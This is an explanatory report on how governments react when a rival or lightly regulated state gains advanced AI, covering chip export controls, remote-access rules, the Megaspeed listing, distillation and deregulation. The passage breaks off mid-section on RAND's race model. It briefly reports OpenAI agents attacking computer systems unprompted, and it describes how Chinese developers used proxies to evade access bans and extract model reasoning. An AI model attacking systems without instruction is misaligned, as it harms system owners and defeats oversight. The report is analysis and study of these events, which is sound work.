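# How states respond when a rival or a lightly regulated country suddenly gains advanced AI

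## Why a sudden gain in AI abroad alarms other governments

A sudden capability gain is a rise in one country's artificial intelligence (AI), industrial or military ability that is too fast for other governments' normal planning to absorb. It might happen because a rival's developers leap ahead, or because a small state with few rules attracts the chips, factories and investment that larger states restrict. Other governments then have to decide how to respond, possibly before they know how large the gain is. Some of the evidence on how they would choose comes from events of the past few years, mainly between the United States and China. The rest comes from economic models and historical analogies, applied to a future in which AI and robots do most of the work.

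### Shulman's regulatory haven

In a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on the long-run effects of AI, described how a small state could gain by permitting construction that a larger one forbids. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had doubted that construction could speed up a hundredfold or more, given how tightly people already restrict new buildings and power plants. Shulman replied with a hypothetical in which the United States forbids explosive construction that would bring its citizens incomes of $1 million or $10 million each. The United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering businesses a favourable environment, could permit that construction on its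 own soil and multiply its income a hundredfold. Shulman thinks it would do so, and that more restrictive governments would come under pressure to change their own rules as they watched.

At present an extra factory is of little use without extra workers to run it, so the size of the workforce limits industrial growth. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, that limit would disappear, and factories could make more robots and more factories until land, energy or minerals ran short. Some researchers call this hypothetical process, which nobody has yet observed, an industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tentatively guesses that robots might at first double in number about once a year. It adds that if the process is fast, a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military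 advantage.

The next step in the argument has more support from observation. Governments do clear the way for construction when the payoff is large enough, and Shulman cites how quickly China and Dubai have built whole cities. If permitting an industry would bring a local government far more revenue than it now has, he expects some government to go out of its way to permit it. A single permissive country is enough, because its output can spread to its trading partners and later (Shulman is thinking far ahead) to the oceans and to space. Other countries therefore cannot prevent the technology's effects by abstaining, and while they hold back, their neighbour grows rich and perhaps militarily dominant.

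Shulman thinks civil nuclear power, the usual example of governments holding back a valuable technology, is a misleading comparison for AI because so little was at stake for any one country. By his account, it was already much safer than fossil fuels when regulators imposed safety requirements that made it too expensive for most markets, and Germany and Japan later turned against it altogether. France gets a very large share of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it cannot supply the whole world with that electricity, or make it ten times cheaper than fossil fuel and export it as hydrogen. The few permissive countries therefore capture only a small part of what nuclear power could offer. Countries that refuse it miss a modest saving on their bills and some cleaner air, and no state lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors.

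By contrast, the great powers either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, because nothing else offered the same military capability. Shulman expects an automated economy to create some of that military demand, along with a far larger economic gain than civil reactors promised. He treats genetically modified crops like nuclear power, because a single permissive country cannot realise their full value for the world and the incentives for politicians are much weaker. He also notes that a country could ban reactors or modified crops on its own, and that plenty of both exist anyway, but holding back an industrial explosion would take an agreement among all the great powers.

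A year earlier, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They argued that AI rules would probably come to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Governments do coordinate on arms control, but they have not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, but they did not rule it out, because large data centres are hard to hide and a few visible disasters could frighten people into action. They thank Shulman for feedback in the paper, so the two arguments are not wholly independent.

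How much a sudden gain in AI alarms other governments depends on its size. If AI and robots raised a permissive country's income by a fifth over a decade, its neighbours could tolerate it, much as Germany has tolerated France's use of nuclear power. The comparison with reactors fails only if the gains are enormous, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The scenario also assumes that international companies can bring their chips and machines into the country, but the United States could forbid this as well as the construction.

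Shulman's haven is a permissive place. Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier asked what else would decide which places gain most from a great economic transition. He drew on his earlier work. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output to a few phases of steady growth (hunting, farming, industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson suggested that another phase might begin within a century, but he called the suggestion weak, and three or so data points cannot support a much stronger one.

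In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considered who would benefit. He thought that inventing the technology helps, but less than technologists assume. Having the inputs, and customers for the outputs, matters more, which favours economies that are already prosperous and well balanced. He argued that flexible law may matter most. An economy that remakes itself within about five years will conflict with existing regulations almost everywhere, so the new industry will not first grow large in a place that needs years of consultation to begin even a small legal change.

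Hanson added that investors must believe the changes will last, so declarations that a government could soon reverse are not enough. This is hard for the governments that look most flexible, because a ruler who can rewrite the rules in a month can rewrite them again the month after. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Immordino and colleagues, 2012) gives this worry some support. It uses a formal model to compare a legal system that fixes its rules before an innovation appears with one that waits to see the technology first. Waiting produced more innovation and growth at intermediate stages of a technology's development, but fixed rules did better at early stages, when governments find it hardest to bind themselves. If the model carries over to AI, a haven's quick lawmaking might help it less at the very start than Hanson's argument suggests.

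### Chips, controls and who has what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes compute as essential to developing, training and deploying AI systems. The supply of compute is unusually vulnerable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). A government with influence over TSMC, its suppliers or its customers can hope to decide who gets the chips. The legal tool for this is the export control, a rule that forbids sending a technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it, or requires a licence to do so.

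Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator to others through channels such as trade, copying, hiring and theft, works against such controls. Some of this spread happens very quickly with AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. AI also spreads through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers have a strong motive to use distillation because they have so little compute of their own. In 2025, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

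In late 2026 the United States leads in AI, with China close behind on models but far behind on compute. Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of China's, according to the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the rest, and none of them has produced a frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index.

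### A rival, a haven and a host

The phrase "gaining AI" can describe different situations for a country, and a response that makes sense in one may be useless in another.

The sudden gain may come in **a great-power rival** with its own developers, army and ambitions. China is the current example, though how close it has come depends on the measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. Stanford's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Both can be true, because a small difference in test scores may take many months to close. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

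A rival's new model can cause alarm well before it overtakes anyone. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model shook financial markets, according to the German broadcaster DW. British and American government testers jointly examined its hacking abilities and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. Their finding covers only cyber abilities, but in that area, at least, the alarm was greater than the test results justified.

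Governments' greatest fear about a rival is military defeat. Shulman compares the danger to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of a few decades gave the American-led coalition a casualty ratio that he puts at hundreds, or a thousand, to one. An industrial explosion might open a comparable gap in a year or two. He told 80,000 Hours that the leader could then field thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and small drones able to find and sabotage nuclear weapons in place. Nuclear deterrence would fail because the weaker side could no longer threaten to retaliate. This is speculation about weapons that nobody has built, and Shulman said in the same interview that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power, but states can still act on the fear. Shulman thinks each bloc would dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant, so the blocs could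 reach a bargain if they act early. If they don't, they may race for the lead.

**A regulatory haven** attracts an activity by permitting what others restrict. It grows through its own policy and keeps a good share of what the activity produces. Shulman's full version, in which the UAE's income rises a hundredfold, is hypothetical, but the early steps are already happening. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has noted that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts five gigawatts of announced data-centre capacity in the UAE alone.

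Lightly regulated countries worry other governments in particular because developers there can build AI unsafely, beyond the reach of anyone else's rules. A government may require careful testing of every powerful model at home and still suffer the consequences if a developer abroad loses control of one, or if someone there uses AI to design a biological weapon before defences against it exist. The government's own rules then become harder to defend, because they reduce its citizens' income without removing the danger. Shulman saw the same problem with any attempt to slow down for safety. When people call for caution because the pace frightens them, their opponents will answer that they should be more afraid of letting another country set it.

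**A host** is a country with foreign-owned data centres on its territory. On a map of computing capacity, it can look just like a haven. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate what a country's firms do from what happens on its territory, and the two can differ widely. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam's firms hold one position and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link by itself gives a government control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a new Microsoft data centre abroad may add a lot to the company's capacity but little to the host state's power.

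American officials have had to deal with this distinction in practice. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim described an earlier version of the US chip rules that required one licence for Microsoft to build a data centre in the UAE and another for the Emirati company G42 to import chips itself. The UAE is therefore at least partly a host, though Shulman portrays it as a haven.

When a country hosts advanced AI chips, other governments worry more about where the chips go next than about the host's own ambitions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

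Countries that neither build frontier models nor host much compute are uneasy for a different reason, economic dependence. If their hospitals, banks and armies come to run on AI in someone else's data centres, the owner can raise the price or cut them off. *Europe 2031* treats compute as insurance against this, reasoning that a company or country will think twice before restricting a continent that holds half the world's supply. Europe is far from that position. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single American cluster that Amazon has built with Anthropic.

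### Five ways to respond

A government that sees a sudden gain in AI abroad can try to cut off the chips, computing power and models that the gain depends on. It can speed up its own development and loosen the rules that slow it down. It can draw the other country into its bloc by offering technology or protection on certain conditions. It can try to stop the programme by sabotage or force. Or it can accept the shift in power and negotiate limits on how each side uses AI.

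## Cutting off chips, computing and models

Advanced AI depends on inputs that only a few companies supply, so a government alarmed by another country's progress can try to cut those inputs off. The United States has been trying to do this to China since October 2022. It started with chips and the machines that make them, and by late 2026 it was also restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Its newest rules therefore also affect Malaysia, Singapore and other states that are not its rivals in AI.

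### The case for slowing a rival

Dario Amodei, who wants his own industry to slow down, has made a prominent argument for these controls. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He believes the danger could be greatly reduced by having an extra year or two to work on making AI behave as intended before models reach critical levels of capability.

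A country that slows down alone lets others catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that American law set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people. The United States would also seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

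*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes the strategy behind this position. According to the report, Anthropic and many "tech hawks" think the United States has a limited window in which to use its lead in compute, because full recursive self-improvement may be only months away. Compute matters more at that point because, if AI does the research, a country's chips determine how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can try. A lead that would otherwise fade could become decisive. And if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

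With a lead of about six months, American developers that slowed down alone could spend roughly that long on extra safety work before China caught up. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so the rest of the time has to come from slowing China, either by agreement or by using export controls to deny it the means to go faster. An agreement needs China's consent and a way to check that both sides comply. Much of the appeal of export controls is that they don't need that consent.

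The weakest premise is that the lead will be decisive. Rhodium treats this as the fundamental question, because the effects of full recursive self-improvement might be gradual. A rival that fell behind could then catch up later, and there would be less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict controls now. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how it would turn into military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company competes with Chinese developers. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia, has the opposite interest. He argues that tighter controls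 would push China towards self-reliance instead of leaving it dependent on American chips.

### The machines that make chips

Export controls can cover the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon, at the start of the chip supply chain. A handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the most advanced ones. The US controls of October 2022 required licences to send such machines to China's advanced chip factories, and restricted Americans from helping those factories in person. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, covered more types of machine. It also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade-law briefing *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The Dutch and Japanese governments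 began to license their own companies' machines in 2023, at some cost to their exporters. Without the Dutch and Japanese controls, China could have bought from ASML or Tokyo Electron the machines it could no longer buy from American firms.

BIS keeps an Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence, which BIS often refuses. A listed company could get round this by ordering through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

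The rule lasted about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, when China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* explains. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. The United States gave up an enforcement tool to get materials that China could withhold.

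### Chips

The controls on finished chips have changed direction several times. In October 2022 the United States required licences to export chips above certain performance levels to China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to catch them. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because two years of changing rules had left some doubt, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Supplying a Chinese company's Indonesian subsidiary therefore requires the same permission as supplying its parent.

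The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case so far of third countries helping to defeat a US control on AI. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days, to control chips worldwide. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy freely and limited how many advanced chips most other countries could import. The briefing *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes it as a bargain in which countries and companies that accepted security conditions would get the large clusters needed to train the best models. Many governments that considered themselves friendly to the US disliked where the rule placed them. Poland and Portugal, for example, were outside the top group despite belonging to NATO and the European Union. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that partners and allies protested,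 along with industry, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration then loosened some controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets the agency decide case by case on licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it would previously have been expected to refuse. Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

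BIS writes these rules and the Justice Department can prosecute people who break them, but the companies that sell the chips do much of the daily checking. Smugglers still get some chips through. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures may be one sign of this smuggling, and the black market may be another. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market. That price suggests that the controls are making chips scarce in China and that some sellers still deliver them.

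### Orders placed with foreign factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own, but it still needs a factory to make them, and the best factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. The manufacturer may not know who will end up with the chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

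BIS responded to this problem in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Under its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a factory must presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised company designed it. The factory can overcome this presumption in certain ways, such as having a trusted packaging company confirm that the chip has too few transistors to be one. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

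The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the change beyond China, to designers in any place where importing advanced AI chips requires a licence, and adds five countries to that group. A start-up designing chips in Singapore or Brazil may now find it harder to get them made, even if it has no Chinese customers.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

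Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one abroad, exchanging only instructions and results across the border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that US controls did not prevent such rentals because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Remote access became important to Chinese developers. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

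The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It keeps part of the old interpretation and controls the chips instead of the rental. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, but the rule still covers them because the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. US export law usually exempts foreign products with only a little American content, but Morrison Foerster points out that this rule does not, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the need for a licence.

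"Significant" here means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, the level at which the rule starts to apply. BIS calculates each chip's rating by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. The largest training clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese bank or university could still rent a useful amount of computing under this limit, but a frontier developer would exceed it almost immediately.

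A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning ones that share work and data over a network as a single system. Unconnected sites still count separately, but training one large model across them would be slow and awkward. Running a finished model for customers would be much easier to split up, so the limit may restrict training more than everyday use. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be among the main subjects of the public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 2027.

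Online shops and social media companies are exempt when they use the chips to recommend products or posts. BIS thinks such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Companies may also use the exemption to hide other work, since the same hardware can train a language model and American officials cannot easily see what a chip in Johor is being used for.

The rule is legally harder to apply to data centres that already have Chinese customers, because their chips arrived before it existed and there may be no new export to license. It does cover later changes of use, such as taking on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. It also gives existing suppliers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In practice, suppliers without a licence risk losing their next delivery of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's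 claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", which is unsurprising because BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing was not an export.

Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with someone else. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian firm would therefore need a licence to equip a data centre in Johor with these chips, while an exempt company such as Microsoft could equip one there without a licence. The rule will probably lead these countries to host American-owned computing and make it harder for them to own much themselves.

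Their governments also have to help. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. So far Malaysia seems to be cooperating. The Business Times reported in November that Malaysia planned to warn data centres about blacklisted firms, and that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7% in about a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, although such prices move for many reasons. Five governments that each depend on American chips and markets have less bargaining power than the large group of countries, many of them close US allies, that protested against the Diffusion Rule.

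The rule's origins may affect how long it lasts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. (The Trump administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Rhodium notes that the rule appeared days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. A rule that other parts of the government bypassed BIS to write, just before a summit, could also be traded away at a later one, as the Affiliates Rule was. That is a guess, and the rule is in force.

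Two other provisions matter more for a country hoping to become a regulatory haven. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates, the permissive state in Shulman's example. A haven like the one he describes would need vast numbers of chips before its factories could multiply. As long as the best chips depend on American technology, the United States can slow such a haven without passing any law about construction, even if the haven has done nothing wrong.

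### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, has done more than any other company to draw attention to rented computing. It began buying Nvidia hardware in 2023 and, with its affiliates, had imported at least $4.6 billion worth by November 2025. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites figures from Bloomberg, which described the firm as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips.

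On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List. The six others are Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, four affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and the Singapore company Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian firms, Speedmatrix. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Business Times, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

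The seven firms now need a licence for anything that US export rules cover, including software and spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The legal standard for listing them was low. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the order cites a significant risk that the firms are or will become involved in diverting chips, but does not claim that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. A risk-based standard lets a government act before it has proof, which is useful when the concern is a sudden gain, but it also means a foreign company can lose its main supplier before any court finds that it broke the law.

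The United States acted slowly in this case. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, seventeen months before BIS blacklisted the company. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months while the Treasury Secretary and others pressed for it. The listing went through only after news broke of close ties between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. By then billions of dollars' worth of chips were already in the region, and the listing did not disable them.

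Nvidia has meanwhile been enforcing its own limits. Downing reported in early November that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. A private quota can take effect faster than a regulation, but Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, and outsiders can't easily check how strictly it enforces a quota.

Singapore is running its own investigation, and its prime minister has said it is working with the United States on enforcement. The case is awkward for Singapore because renting computing to a Chinese company was not in itself illegal under US export rules at the time, and the country promotes itself to foreign investors as a place with predictable rules.

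### Model outputs

Distillation lets a developer with too few chips save some computing by training its model on another model's answers. No US export licence covers this. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but distillation doesn't require the weights, and BIS deleted the category covering them in November 2026.

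In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a public advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but they object that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use on an industrial scale.

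Chinese developers use fairly simple methods, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among staff. They also route questions through cloud providers and through resellers that automatically hide where a request came from. A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" gets them past bans on Chinese users. If a model's developer blocks one route, software switches to another. Some also try to extract the model's written reasoning along with its answers, because a new model learns more when it is trained on how a problem was solved.

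The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Token counts cannot establish that, because they do not show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. The reported effects of blocking it are more informative. Sources told The Business Times that better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had partly caused the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model. But Z.AI had just released a smaller model that it said matched the performance of much larger ones, so the delay did not stop its progress.

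An advisory is not binding, so developers have to enforce it themselves by spotting suspicious patterns among millions of ordinary customers. Stricter identity checks will also inconvenience honest users in the countries where the proxies operate. Closing a model to all foreign customers would be more effective, and in 2026 foreign users faced limits on access to Claude models. But a developer that shuts out foreign customers loses revenue and gives other countries a reason to build or buy alternatives.

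### China's own export list

China also restricts technology exports. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. In 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. This gave it a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm, the app's most valuable part.

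The draft mirrors the American controls in form, but the United States restricts chips that China cannot yet replace, while many of China's best models are open-weight. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it even if the catalogue restricts its export. The new entries could do more to stop Chinese companies from moving their engineers, methods or ownership abroad, or from selling newer technology to foreigners. If they also cover open-weight models, Chinese developers would have to choose between obeying them and continuing to publish freely, which is how many of them have won users overseas. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil that runs Chinese models on Nvidia chips might then need permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

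## Speeding up and loosening rules at home

Export controls depend on chip makers, allied governments and customs officers, any of whom may let the chips through. A government that fears another country's growth can also try to speed up growth at home, which requires no foreign government's consent. If the threat proves smaller than it seemed, the country still has the power stations and data centres it built. Much of this effort involves removing rules, since supporters argue that rules other countries do not share mostly drive the regulated activity abroad.

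### The White House and the "Great Divergence"

The Trump administration has made this case in economic terms. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published in January, is named after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It gives no firm answer, but concludes that AI could significantly raise the output of countries that embrace it, and presents faster innovation, new infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports as the route to American dominance. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the comparison in April.

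The council collected nine forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP, ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. Goldman Sachs, near the middle, expects 7% over ten years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year. The highest figure comes from a 2001 paper in which Hanson modelled machines that can do every human task. It is an annual growth rate, while the other forecasts are for a total rise. The council's paper is about a second Great Divergence, but it largely leaves out AGI, the kind of AI most likely to cause one.

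AI-related investment also raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. The council compares this to the railway boom. Building data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not they later make anyone more productive, so the increase doesn't rule out the lowest forecasts, although the council thinks it seems to.

Europe is the council's example of a region falling behind. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and private investors put about $50 billion into AI there between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. The council also says the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the total. But some of its other figures are evidence against a widening gap. It cites a Microsoft estimate that Israel's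 best models were only 11 months behind the best American ones, even though Israel ranked last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200. Israel and Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person. If most of the gain comes from using AI, a country could benefit without leading AI development.

The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that deregulation would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, raising output by 6 to 17% by 2045. That estimate covers the administration's deregulation of the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI rules in particular. The measures most directly related to AI include a July 2025 order to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply, a tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately, and a December 2025 order aimed at state-level barriers.

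### How one country's rules press on another's

The most familiar form of pressure is the threat that companies will leave. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the US Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster. Mateusz's critique of racing, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes similar warnings from Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Altman, Wang and Schmidt all had money or reputations invested in the industry, and the council's paper has no figures on companies moving abroad to escape rules. The threat is more credible for data centres than for most factories, because customers can use data centres over a network from another country. Governments already compete for them with public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and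 They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports a calculation that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion.

Voters could add to the pressure to loosen rules if they saw neighbouring countries growing much richer, as in Shulman's scenario. The evidence so far suggests that a slow relative decline isn't enough. The EU's share of world output had been shrinking for four decades when it adopted its AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, in 2024. No government has yet had a neighbour whose income doubled every year or two.

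Defence ministries need less persuading, because a small lead in weapons can matter more to them than one in income. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued three memoranda on adopting AI at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the department would treat barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks, and would measure how quickly its main projects adopted AI. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

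The Pentagon decided that falling behind was worse than deploying AI it could not fully trust. In a memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to behave as people intend. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that officials will now judge success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability.

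### RAND's model of the race

If two countries both reason like Hegseth, both can end up worse off. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, try to work out when this happens. They describe the race as a game between two countries, such as the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected.

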